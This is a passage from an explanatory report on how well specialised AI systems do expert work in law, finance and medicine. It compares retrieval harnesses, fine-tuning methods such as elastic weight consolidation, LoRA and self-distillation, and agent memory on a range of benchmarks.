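*Hallucination-Free?*, a 2024 study by Varun Magesh, Faiz Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale, tested legal research products that some vendors had advertised as avoiding invented citations. The researchers put about 200 questions to each product and counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it, even if all its citations were real. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33%, and GPT-4 without retrieval on about 43%.

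In one example, Lexis+ AI wrote that courts judge abortion laws by the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. *Casey* did set that standard, but the US Supreme Court overruled the decision in 2022.

The difference between 43% and 17% may not be due to retrieval alone, because the vendors' products may have used different models or several at once, and their prompts and filters differed too. Retrieval still reduced the errors a good deal, but it was far from eliminating them. Both the models and the products have changed since then, so the percentages are out of date.

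*AI-Powered Lawyering*, a 2025 randomized trial by Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues, had law students do six legal tasks with Vincent AI, a legal product built on retrieval, with OpenAI's o1-preview, a general model, or with no AI. Both systems improved the students' work. On the tasks where they clearly raised productivity, the gains ranged from 38% to 115% with Vincent and from 34% to 140% with o1-preview. Students who used o1-preview wrote deeper analyses but included some hallucinations, while those who used Vincent had about as many hallucinations as students without AI.

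In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI put around 200 research questions to three legal products, ChatGPT and lawyers. ChatGPT, which could search the web, and the legal products were right about 80% of the time, compared with 71% for the lawyers. The legal products scored about six points higher than ChatGPT on whether an answer relied on suitable authorities, which is where one would expect a curated law library to help.

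Neither study tested the same model with and without the legal retrieval system, so the size of the gain from retrieval remains uncertain. The quality of the sources may matter more to lawyers than the total score, because they can't submit a correct conclusion to a court with a bad citation. A program can flag overruled judgments with a simple lookup, as it can flag replaced clauses, but deciding whether a valid judgment supports a particular sentence requires a reader who understands both texts.

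### Six tools for an investment analyst

Finance provides the cleanest comparison, because researchers ran three models in two harnesses. Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026) at the company Samaya AI created *FrontierFinance*, a benchmark of 220 research requests written by former analysts and bankers. An easy request is to find how many people US Steel employs. A hard one is to identify Nike's newly announced partner for a certain year, then use several companies' filings to work out how much of the partner's revenue is at stake.

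Each request has an average of about 52 criteria, and an answer's score is the share it meets, as judged by a majority of three language models. The simpler harness gave each model only its own built-in web search. The specialised one, Finance Agent v2, had six tools: web search, access to company filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a source of market prices, a page reader, a search function for long pages, and a calculator.

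| Model | Web search only | Six finance tools | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20.7% | 43.5% | +22.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.0% | 45.0% | +12.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.7% | 30.5% | −0.2 |

The finance tools more than doubled GPT-5.5's score, though they raised its average cost per request from $0.55 to $2.80. GPT-5.5 was the weakest of the three models with web search but came close to Opus 4.8 with the finance tools. Testing models in only one harness can therefore give the wrong idea of which is better.

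Gemini 3.1 Pro gained nothing. It made about as many tool calls as Opus 4.8, but it did much less reasoning and its final answers averaged 859 tokens, around half the length of the other models' answers. It is hard to cover 52 criteria in an answer that short, whatever the tools return. But length can't fully explain the result, because Zhang and colleagues found no clear relationship between answer length and score across the models.

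Newer models also did better with the same six tools:

| Older model | Score | Newer model | Score | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 43.5% | GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.8% | +3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.0% | Claude Fable 5 | 49.2% | +4.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.5% | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 46.3% | +15.8 |

The paper claims in its results section that the harness matters more than the model, but in its conclusion only that it matters as much. The second claim fits the numbers better, because changing the harness moved scores by 0 to 23 points, and the scores of the nine models in the finance harness spanned 19 points.

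The claim that the harness matters more also rests on Samaya's own system, which had the highest score at 56.0% and cost less than half as much as Fable 5. But that system combines custom models with Samaya's own tools and index of financial data, so this result doesn't show how much the harness contributes. Samaya also wrote the benchmark and kept about 4,300 further requests from the same process for internal development and future releases. If it used those requests to improve its system, then that system, unlike the other models, was developed on questions like the ones in the benchmark.

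Opus 4.8 had the best score with web search, 33.0%, and gained 12.0 points from the finance tools. Switching to Fable 5 added another 4.2 points, and switching to Samaya's full system added 6.8 more, giving the best overall score of 56.0%.

### Where the finance tools stop helping

Finance tools work so well here because 74% of the criteria require facts, many of them from company filings. The agents used the tools in a sensible order, first searching, then reading documents, then doing calculations.

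A model's memory can still cause problems. For 26.7% of the pages it tried to read, Fable 5 went straight to a website that had not come up in its searches. Some of these addresses didn't exist, and some sites blocked the program. These requests failed much more often than requests for pages the search had found, and the error messages took up space in the context.

Requests without a defined set of documents remained the hardest. The best systems met only 33% of the criteria when they had to find promising companies, and 39% when they had to analyze an industry or the wider economy. The search tool can look up any company the agent names, but the agent has to choose which companies to include. Experts may also disagree about which ones belong, so the systems probably lost some points for reasonable answers that differed from the rubric.

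The overall scores suggest that the systems' answers are far from finished work. Some of the benchmark's criteria are labeled essential, meaning that an answer would be significantly incomplete without them. Samaya's best system met 61.7% of these and Fable 5 met 57.6%. Professionals' documents earned only about 74 points in *FinProBench*, so expecting a perfect score may be unrealistic, but an analyst would still have to add a good deal to the average answer here.

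### Added systems compared with newer models

A gain of three points means more at 79% than at 30%, because fewer errors are left to remove. A fairer comparison is the share of the remaining errors that a change removes:

$$\text{errors removed} = \frac{S_{\text{after}} - S_{\text{before}}}{100 - S_{\text{before}}}.$$

For o3 in the single medical panel, this is 3.3 / 21.4, or about 15%. The same calculation for the other comparisons gives:

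| Field | What changed | Gain in points | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | System: o3 alone → one panel | 3.3 | 15% |
| Diagnosis | System: o3 alone → several panels | 6.9 | 32% |
| Diagnosis | Model: GPT-4o → o3 | 29.3 | 58% |
| Medical data and images | Model: Opus 5 → Opus 5.5 | 25.3 | 37% |
| Medical data and images | Model: GPT-5.6 Sol → GPT-6 Astra | 16.0 | 24% |
| Finance | System: finance tools for GPT-5.5 | 22.8 | 29% |
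| Finance | System: finance tools for Opus 4.8 | 12.0 | 18% |
| Finance | System: finance tools for Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.2 | none |
| Finance | Model: Gemini 3.1 Pro → Gemini 3.6 Flash | 15.8 | 23% |
| Finance | Model: Opus 4.8 → Fable 5 | 4.2 | 8% |
| Finance | Model: GPT-5.5 → GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.3 | 6% |

In medicine, newer models account for most of the measured improvement. In finance, adding tools improved results for two of the three models more than switching to a newer model from the same company did. Small differences between rows mean little, because "errors" is a loose term for missed rubric criteria and the steps between models differ in size.

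The fields may differ because the specialised harness in finance supplies facts that the plain one has difficulty reaching. In the diagnosis test, the gatekeeper gives every system the same information on request and the model already has the medical knowledge, so the panel can improve only the choice of questions and the reasoning. In a hospital whose records the model couldn't otherwise read, specialised tools would probably add much more than MAI-DxO did.

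The gains from better models and better harnesses also depend on each other. Opus 5.5 used subagents that Opus 5 did not, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same six finance tools as the other models but did no better with them. A system can also add less to a better model, as with the panel that helped weaker models most. So a firm can't estimate the total gain by adding the best harness gain to the best model gain.

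The missing experiment in law would be inexpensive. A vendor could run the model inside its product on the same questions three times: alone, with ordinary web search, and with the full legal library. Lawyers who don't know which version produced each answer would then grade the answers and check whether each cited case supports the sentence that cites it.

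## Does further training of the weights make a model an expert?

Most specialised systems for medicine, law and finance leave the model's weights as they were. Further training changes them, so it might improve the model's judgment as well as its information. Each training step moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}}).$$

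The gradient ∇L measures how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. The loss covers only the current training examples, so a step can make the model worse at everything else without raising the loss.

### How learning one rule can damage another

Take a toy model with two weights that predicts how many years the firm spreads an asset's cost over. For machines its output is w₁, and for vehicles it is w₁ + w₂. The firm has already trained it on machines, so w₁ is 8 and w₂ is 0. Now the firm trains it on vehicles, which it writes off over four years. The loss is

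$$L = (w_1 + w_2 - 4)^2.$$

At the start, the gradient is 2 × (8 + 0 − 4) = 8 for both weights. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step lowers each by 0.8.

| Training steps on vehicles | w₁ | w₂ | Years for machines (should be 8) | Years for vehicles (should be 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 7.2 | −0.8 | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 6.72 | −1.28 | 6.72 | 5.44 |
| Many | 6 | −2 | 6 | 4 |

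The model has learned the rule for vehicles and lost the one for machines. Setting w₁ = 8 and w₂ = −4 would satisfy both rules, but the new data included no machines, so training did not move the weights toward those values. This is a small example of catastrophic forgetting. A real model has billions of weights, and many of them affect a large number of tasks.

### Replay, penalties and added parts

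The most direct defence against forgetting is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data. In the toy model, the loss becomes (w₁ − 8)² + (w₁ + w₂ − 4)², which is zero only when the model gets both rules right.

A firm that fine-tunes somebody else's model can replay its own earlier schedules, but usually not the text the model learned contract law from. *Continual Learning of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that suppliers typically don't release their training data along with the weights. The firm has to make do with public text or model-generated examples. *The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, by Bell, Quarantiello and colleagues, includes the use of generated examples in its review of the field.

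Another defence penalises changes to the weights that mattered for the old task. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) introduced the best-known version, elastic weight consolidation. It works like this:

1. After training on the old task A, the program saves the weights θ*_A.
2. It estimates an importance F_i for each weight, by measuring how strongly the model's probability for the right answer reacts to that weight.
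3. During training on the new task B, it adds a penalty that pulls each weight back toward its saved value like a spring. The more important the weight, the stiffer the spring.

In symbols, the program minimises

$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i})^2, \qquad F_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x, \theta)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right],$$

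where λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Suppose that in the toy model w₁ has an importance of 1. The importance of w₂ is 0, because the answer for machines doesn't depend on it. The penalty then holds w₁ at 8, w₂ moves freely to −4, and both rules survive. The program does need some old data to estimate the importances, though perhaps not much. For the small image networks in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), 200 samples were enough.

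Problems arise when the old rule should be replaced. If the firm changes its period for machines from eight years to ten and λ is 2, the program minimises (w₁ − 10)² + (w₁ − 8)² and gives nine years, which is wrong under either rule.

A firm can also leave the old weights untouched and train a small addition. The usual method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It replaces a large table of weights W with

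$$W' = W + BA,$$

where B and A are two narrow tables and only they change. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. With a width of 16, B and A together hold about 131,000, or less than 1% as many. Removing the addition restores the old model exactly, and a firm could keep one addition for each client. But somebody or something has to pick the right one for each task. SiliconANGLE (2025) also notes that LoRA often gives lower quality than full fine-tuning, although the company Thinking Machines Lab says its version can match it.

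The addition can still disturb other abilities while it is switched on. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) trained models on newer text and compared what they gained with what they lost. Gains and losses rose together across models, learning rates and LoRA sizes, which suggests that a gently updated model forgets less partly because it learns less. Some versions still gained more than they lost.

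### Learning from the model's own answers

Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce an expert's answer word for word. An expert may phrase and order things quite differently from the model, so training also pushes the weights toward somebody else's style. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, had the model practise on its own answers instead:

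1. The model reads a question and writes an answer.
2. A second copy of the model, the teacher, reads the same question along with an expert's answer to it.
3. For each token of the first copy's answer, the program compares the probabilities that the two copies give to every possible next token.
4. Training moves the first copy's probabilities toward the teacher's.

The method depends on the teacher making good use of the expert's answer. On a test of choosing the correct tool call, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, solved 42% of problems by itself and 100% when it acted as the teacher and had a worked example to read. The team then trained one model on tool use, science questions and medical questions in turn. The model kept each skill while learning the next, whereas with ordinary fine-tuning each skill deteriorated as soon as training moved on.

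*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a model that only imitated a teacher model's answers forgot more than one that practised on its own answers, so the teacher alone doesn't explain why the second model forgot less.

Self-distillation takes about 2.5 times the computation of ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long. It also needs a capable model to start with. With a model of 3 billion weights, it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on the science questions, but it did four points better with 7 billion weights and seven points better with 14 billion.

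On-policy self-distillation can make models that reason at length before they answer less accurate. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) reports that five such models all did worse on competition problems after training on math problems for which the teacher was given full solutions. Qwen3-1.7B fell from 37.2% to 30.8%, while OLMo-7B-Think fell only from 61.2% to 60.4%. A teacher that has the solution rarely needs to reconsider, so it gives a low probability to words such as "wait" and "hmm", which reasoning models use when they begin to reconsider. The student learns to answer with the teacher's confidence even though it doesn't have the solution.

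Shenfeld and colleagues had found the opposite with a reasoning model from the same OLMo family, which improved from 31.2% to 43.7% on medical questions. The two results are compatible, because the medical examples contained only short answers, and Kaur and colleagues also saw less damage when they gave the teacher only the final answer. The medical test also measured the trained skill rather than long reasoning on other problems. Losing self-correction is a serious side effect for expert work, because failing to check is already one of the main ways models go wrong.

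### How much real models forget

Forgetting may be less severe in practice than the older literature suggests. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared nearly 30 pairs of models before and after a stage of further training, on about 100 groups of test questions. They counted each question separately:

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\text{question } i \text{ right before and wrong after}],$$

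and subtracted the share that lucky guesses would explain. Most kinds of training caused low to moderate forgetting, where "moderate" means 10% to 20% of the questions. Larger models generally forgot less. Training on long reasoning also produced large gains in math and logic.

Some of what looked like forgetting was only a change in how the model responded. After extra training on code, for example, a model might answer a question about a US president and then keep writing code, making the answer hard to extract. A better prompt can sometimes recover this kind of knowledge.

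At a research seminar in October 2025, one talk was titled "The Myth of Catastrophic Forgetting". Christopher Kanan, one of the organisers, argued there that researchers should not focus on minimising forgetting, but on maximising the competence a model keeps and carries over to new tasks for a given amount of computing. That is a sensible goal for a developer, but for a firm using the model, losing 10% of what it knew is serious if that includes the firm's tax rules, even if the model has become better at logic.

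### When a network stops learning

A network that trains for long enough can also lose its ability to learn new things, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained image networks on thousands of small tasks in a row, each of which was to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. The tasks didn't get harder, but networks that had reached up to 88% accuracy on the early ones did little better than a much simpler linear network by the 2,000th, and sometimes did worse.

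In related experiments, many of the networks' units had stopped responding or had come to duplicate one another. The group's remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps replacing a few of the least useful units:

1. The program carries out an ordinary training step.
2. It updates a running score u_i for the usefulness of each unit i:

$$u_i \leftarrow 0.99\,u_i + 0.01\,|h_i|\sum_k |w_{ik}|,$$

where h_i is the unit's output and w_ik are the weights that pass it on.

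3. Every so often it picks the unit with the lowest score, leaving out recently replaced ones. In one experiment this happened about once every 200 steps in a layer of 512 units.
4. It gives that unit random new incoming weights and sets the outgoing ones to zero, so the new unit doesn't disturb what the network already does.

In one experiment, networks had to recognise a growing number of kinds of object, up to 100. An ordinary network ended up 5% less accurate than one trained from scratch. Continual backpropagation removed this deficit, and simpler methods that keep the weights small also helped in several tests.

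These experiments don't support Sutton's further claim that the same ideas can cure forgetting. In the experiment with 100 kinds of object, the team kept training on the old kinds so that forgetting wouldn't affect the result. In the experiment with pairs of objects, it tested each network only on the current pair.

Language models lose plasticity too, though slowly. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) reports on models with 5 million to 314 million weights, trained on eight languages in rotation. After each round, the researchers measured how quickly a copy of the model learned Vietnamese. All the models eventually learned it more slowly. The slowdown began after the first round for the smallest model, and after the seventh, or about 280 billion tokens of training, for one with 83 million weights. It began later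 in larger models, but the delay grew more slowly than model size. The researchers have not yet found a way to prevent the loss in language models.

A few hundred depreciation schedules fall far short of these amounts of text, so a firm that fine-tunes a large model should worry about forgetting first. Loss of plasticity matters more to a developer that wants to keep updating the same weights for years.

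### Bridgewater's lesson in what to read

The best case for fine-tuning comes from work by the hedge fund Bridgewater and Thinking Machines Lab. *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to sort the documents that reach the fund's investors each day. Three of its six tasks were to judge relevance, for instance whether a central bank document signals the direction of interest rates. The other three were to separate new analysis from boilerplate in documents and emails.

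The investors found these decisions easy to make but hard to explain. They judged an article about Donald Trump's claim to Greenland irrelevant to US markets, but one about his threat of new tariffs on China relevant. Five leading general models agreed with the investors about half the time when given only a plain description of each task. Instructions written by the investors raised agreement to between 74% and 78%, still below the minimum of 80% they wanted, and rewriting the prompts automatically did not raise it further.

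The team first bought labels from outside vendors, but many of the labels were wrong. To find the errors, the team trained a model on the purchased labels and had the model label the same documents again. An expert decided the cases where the model's label differed from the vendor's. This saves a lot of expert time, but it can miss mistakes that the vendors made consistently, because the model learns those too.

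To make the final model, the team trained Qwen3-235B, a large open model, with reinforcement learning. The model answered each question several times, and training favoured the answers that scored above the average for that question. The team added three things to this method. It cycled through the six tasks, training on one batch of examples from each in turn. It capped how strongly any single token could affect an update. It also used a penalty to keep the model close to a teacher, an earlier version of itself, which the team replaced whenever a newer version scored higher than all previous ones on a separate set of examples.

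| System | Average accuracy on the six tasks |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-235B, full recipe | 84.7% |
| The same without replacing the teacher | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.5 with the investors' instructions | 78.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with the investors' instructions | 78.0% |
| Fine-tuned without the cap | 74.6% |
| Fine-tuned without a teacher | 72.4% |
| Fine-tuned without taking turns | 72.2% |

The full recipe made 29.8% fewer errors than GPT-5.5, the best of the general models, and cost about a fourteenth as much to run. But if any one of the three additions had been left out, the fine-tuned model would have done worse than a general model with a good prompt. A firm can't count on an improvement just because it has expert labels and a fine-tuning service.

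This is evidence that training can convey judgments that experts can't put into words, as one would expect from Dwarkesh Patel's saxophone example. But it doesn't show that the model is an expert investor. Choosing a label or a cutting point is a small part of an analyst's job, and about 15% of the model's answers still differed from the investors'. That rate may be fine for a reading list, where an irrelevant article wastes a minute, but it would be far too high for depreciation schedules.

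Both companies also benefit from a good result. Thinking Machines sells Tinker, the training service the team used, and the article recommends it. The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* points out that the numbers come from the companies' internal evaluation. The general models got written instructions, but the article doesn't describe a test in which they could look up similar labelled documents, which might have narrowed the gap. The general models also predate GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5. Su and colleagues saw little progress from one generation to the next on these tasks, so the newer models may not have closed the gap.

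### New facts, recalled and used

A model can learn a new fact from training and still fail to act on it. *Memorization vs. Reasoning* (2025) gives the example of a model that has memorised that the clothing chain H&M left Russia but still recommends its shops in Moscow. The benchmark ImprintBench, from *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs*, divides this problem into six abilities. Suppose the firm now spreads the cost of its machines over ten years instead of eight, and a model has learned this from a memo. Questions like these would test each ability:

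| Ability | Question |
|---|---|
| Acquisition | What did the memo change? |
| Temporal update | How many years does the firm use for machines? (Ten, no longer eight) |
| Referential resolution | Does the change the auditor asked for apply to the new lathe? |
| Composition | What is the annual charge on a $48,000 machine? ($4,320, after subtracting a tenth for resale) |
| Implicit relevance | Can you draft next year's budget? |
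| Boundary awareness | How many years does the firm use for boats? (It has no rule, and the model should say so) |

ImprintBench draws its real questions from news events, changes to open-source software and individual users' histories. Systems that retrieve documents and systems that train on new information both failed in systematic ways. So both kinds of system have a gap between knowing a fact and using it, and a better search tool won't close that gap.

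Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether a model could both recall and use new facts. They trained it on Wikipedia articles about natural disasters that happened after its original training. They then asked it direct questions about details, such as which regions an earthquake affected. They also asked indirect questions that required the same facts but didn't mention the event, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year.

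| How the model got the facts | Direct questions, all details right | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| The right article in the context | 91% | 100% |

Simply training on the articles hardly worked, so a firm that trains a model on its accounting manual may gain very little unless somebody first turns the manual into questions and answers. Self-distillation came close to the result in the last row, where the model always got the correct article. Ordinary search sometimes returns the wrong article, so in practice self-distillation could do better or worse than search. The collection had only about 200,000 tokens, though, and a model that does well on questions about one year's disasters may do much worse on the varied questions in ImprintBench.

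### When the weights have to change

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) examines which kinds of change a model can handle through its context and which require new weights. The July study compared eight methods on the same small model, Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off. Two methods improved written instructions without changing the weights. Four (ordinary fine-tuning, self-distillation and two forms of reinforcement learning) changed all the weights. The other two compressed what the model had read into small temporary or added components. After each stage of learning, the researchers tested the model on the current, earlier and later stages.

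| What changed | What worked | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The task: tool use, then finance, then biology | Self-distillation ended at or above its starting score on all three | One method of rewriting instructions gained almost 40% in finance and lost nearly all of it during biology |
| Facts in Wikipedia, month by month | Rewritten instructions picked up the most new facts; reinforcement learning picked up some and kept the old ones better | With self-distillation, the score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 |
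| Company filings from 2015 to 2020, used to predict share prices | Self-distillation reached about 62% on later years | Rewritten instructions and the main form of reinforcement learning did worse on later years |
| An email program that the agent's own actions altered | Written procedures and fine-tuning both helped | Success fell as the chains of actions got longer |

Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on a stronger agent's successful runs raised its success rate on three-step tasks in the email program from zero to 40%. On ten-step tasks, the fine-tuned model's success rate was 6.7%. Giving a larger model written procedures raised its success rate on the three-step tasks from 32.4% to 46.5%.

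Further training of the weights worked better for new skills and for faint regularities spread over thousands of filings. This makes sense because both are much harder to write down than a changed fact, which fits into a sentence.

The researchers conclude that instructions alone are insufficient in most of the situations they tested, a stronger claim than their evidence supports. None of the eight methods could search a collection of documents, which is the usual way to handle changing facts. A method that keeps rewriting one prompt can delete an old fact to make room for a new one, while a database can store both. Larger models also make better use of what they read.

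The poor result for self-distillation on new facts doesn't necessarily contradict Shenfeld and colleagues, because the two studies used different teachers. In the study with the poor result, the teacher was the model from the previous stage, without the expert's answer to read, so training pulled the model back toward its old answers, as the penalty did in the nine-year example. The 62% on share prices may also overstate what the model learned. Shares tend to rise and fall together, so in a year when most shares rise, a model that nearly always predicts a rise could score well without having learned anything about companies.

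### Corrections, confidential data and retests

The July study used 500 training examples for each new task. The firm owns only 400 machines, too few to supply that many corrected schedules. At ten minutes each, 500 corrections would take the bookkeeper 83 hours. An ordinary correction only marks an entry as wrong, whereas the best training examples show how the expert reached the right one. Rarer and more difficult judgments have fewer examples, so fine-tuning is easiest to set up for frequent, fairly simple decisions like Bridgewater's.

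Errors in the feedback go into the weights. In a later experiment on turning questions into database queries, Bridgewater trained the same Qwen model once on a public data set and once on a version that experts had corrected. The model trained on the corrected data did 12% to 16% better on three other benchmarks. If two of the firm's accountants treat the November purchase differently, the model will learn a mixture of both habits, and nobody can tell from the weights which one it will apply.

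Confidential data are easier to manage in files than in weights. If a client leaves and asks for its records to be erased, the firm can delete the documents and any notes about them. A model trained on those documents may still reproduce parts of them, and the reliable way to remove their influence is to retrain an earlier version without them. A law firm that trains on the files of two clients whose affairs must be kept apart would need separate models, or at least separate LoRA adapters. A firm can keep its data in-house by training an open model itself, but then it gives up the strongest commercial models.

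After every update, someone has to check what else changed. A model that gets 80 of 100 questions right both before and after training may have lost ten correct answers and gained ten others, which is why Harmon and colleagues count each question separately. Small losses are also hard to detect. If the system gets 95% of schedules right, the number of errors in a test of 400 will typically vary by four or five by chance. A drop to 93% adds eight errors on average, so one test could easily miss it.

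Testing everything after each update would solve this, but few organizations could do it. Kanan, Mundt and colleagues call full evaluation after each of many updates computationally prohibitive in *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era*, the report on an October 2025 seminar. Most tests of code run automatically, which helps explain how Cursor can test a new version of its coding model every five hours. An accounting firm would need a bookkeeper to grade at least some of the results.

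### New releases and learning in use

A system learns on the job when what happens in one task changes how it handles the next. Rapid updates of that kind can make a product look as if it does this, but each new release gives every customer the same weights. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) calls persistence the decisive feature. Reasoning longer about a question, or trying it ten times, isn't learning if the system is unchanged afterwards. Even a change to the weights doesn't count if it disappears after each input, as with one of the compression methods in the July study.

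The bookkeeper's correction might reach the developer's training data, but corrections from a hundred other firms might too, and many of those firms do write off their machines over five years. More frequent releases could therefore make the model better at accounting generally without teaching it this firm's rule.

Updating the weights only in releases lets the developer test each version before anyone relies on it. If the weights changed after every conversation, each customer would soon have a model that nobody had tested, and one bad correction could affect all later work until somebody noticed.

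According to Dohare and colleagues, developers have usually added large amounts of new data by discarding the old network and training another from scratch on the old and new data together, which can cost millions of dollars for a large language model. Kanan and colleagues consider this unsustainable. The seminar favoured having the model first pick up new information through its context, with the developer only occasionally transferring what has proved useful into the weights.

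## Can an agent learn a job from notes and memory without retraining?

The seminar favoured having models pick up new information through their context. That information can help a model learn a job only if it lasts beyond the session, so the harness has to store it while the weights stay unchanged.

### How a correction reaches the next task

Most memory systems for agents work in four steps. With the bookkeeper's correction, they look like this:

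1. The harness records what happened: the $9,600 schedule, the tool calls that led to it, and the bookkeeper's objection.
2. A model condenses the record into a one-line note of the eight-year rule.
3. When the next task arrives, the harness or the agent searches the notes and puts the best matches in the context.
4. The model applies the note to the new machine.

Each step can lose something:

| Step | What can get lost | Example |
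|---|---|---|
| Record | Anything nobody said or logged | The bookkeeper fixes the schedule by hand and tells nobody |
| Condense | Reasons, exceptions and limits | The note leaves out that the rule doesn't cover leased machines |
| Retrieve | Notes worded differently from the task | A search for "forklift" misses the note about machines |
| Apply | The instruction itself | The model reads the note and still uses five years |

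*SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured two of these steps. Models wrote skills, which are documents that tell an agent how to do a certain kind of task. Depending on the method, the skills covered 37% to 41% of the key points on average, and the agent opened 60% to 84% of the skills available to it. Skills written by people covered 93% of the points, but the researchers had drawn up the list of points partly from those skills.

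An agent can skip the second and third steps by keeping the whole transcript of its work in the context. This avoids losing details in a summary, but the transcript has to fit and the model has to find the relevant line in it.

### Measuring what experience adds

A high score after a month on the job doesn't show that an agent has learned anything, because it may have been just as good on the first day. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore ran each system on the same cases in two ways. In one it kept its experience from case to case, and in the other it started every case afresh. The benchmark, published in June, covers six domains:

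| Domain | Cases | The agent's job | What it can learn along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 19 | Fix bugs in two open-source programs | Where the relevant code is and how to run the tests |
| Radio monitoring | 90 | Map the occupied channels from repeated scans | Which transmitters go silent and come back |
| Epidemiology | 20 | Estimate survival for 36 groups of patients | Risk factors that five differently designed studies share |
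| Databases | 40 | Answer questions about an unfamiliar database | Obscure column names and inconsistent units |
| Poker | 120 | Play against opponents with fixed habits | Each opponent's habits |
| Sales | 12 | Forecast furniture sales at three stores | How demand grows for each kind of product |

The researchers invented or disguised most of this material so that a model couldn't know it from training. Two or three experts in each field checked that the work was realistic and that earlier cases would help with later ones.

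The gain is the share of the possible improvement that a system achieves through experience:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{without}}}.$$

The first two terms are the system's average scores with and without its experience, and the last is the highest possible average. In the database test, for example, the agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A wrong answer scores 0, and a right one scores 1 minus the share of the queries used, so a right answer after three queries scores 0.8. Over the 40 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code scored 22.05 points with its experience and 8.20 without:

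$$\frac{22.05 - 8.20}{40 - 8.20} = \frac{13.85}{31.80} \approx 43.6\%.$$

This was an unusually good result. Averaged over the six domains, the best system had a gain of 25.4%.

### Full transcripts and dedicated memory

That system was also the simplest, since it kept the whole transcript. The others condensed the record. With a notepad, the model keeps rewriting its notes. Mem0 extracts facts after each step and later retrieves the ten most relevant, and ACE updates a playbook after each case. Claude Code keeps one conversation and summarises it when it gets too long.

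| Memory | Model | Gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30 |
| Claude Code | Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $39 |
| Notepad | Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $32 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18 |
| Full transcript | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $63 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full transcript in context works better than dedicated memory systems. Their results clearly support this for ACE and for GPT-5.4's notepad. Mem0 tied with the full transcript on gain but had lower absolute scores, and both results have wide margins of error.

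The transcript's advantage may also depend on the tests being short. An agent can practically keep a full record of 12 to 120 cases, but Patel estimated that six months of work would come to more than 62 million tokens. An agent in a real job would eventually have to condense its experience, and the results on this benchmark suggest that current methods lose a lot when they do this.

Agents sometimes did worse with notes than with no memory. In the poker test, Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds (the standard betting unit) when it played every hand without memory, and 115 when it kept a notepad. The opponents change several times during the test, so notes on one may have misled it against the next. In sales forecasting, however, the notepad worked better than any other system and raised Sonnet 4.6's score from 4.3 to 10.1 out of 12. The agent mostly needs a few growth rates for that task,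 and these are easy to write down. It could also keep its own data files and programs.

A model can show a positive gain and still do poor work. In the epidemiology test, a score of zero means that the model's estimates are no better than using the study's overall average for every group of patients. Sonnet 4.6 improved from −1.58 without memory to −0.78 with a notepad, but it would still have done better by using the average.

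None of these systems changed its weights. The newest model tested was Claude Opus 4.7, so current models may well learn more from the same transcripts.

### Five-level ladders of professional work

The *Continual Learning Exam*, published in October, is closer to an actual job. More than 50 experts wrote its 120 tasks, which cover 89 professional roles. Each task consists of five assignments that build on one another. In one task, a team uses an old version of a processor design. The agent first lists the later bug fixes that affect the team's chip. It uses that list to investigate a faulty counter, then adapts one of the fixes to the old design. The last two assignments are a security review and a notice to customers.

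An agent has to pass each level to unlock the next, and levels it never reaches count as failed. The model's weights stay frozen, but the harness can carry notes between levels and between ladders.

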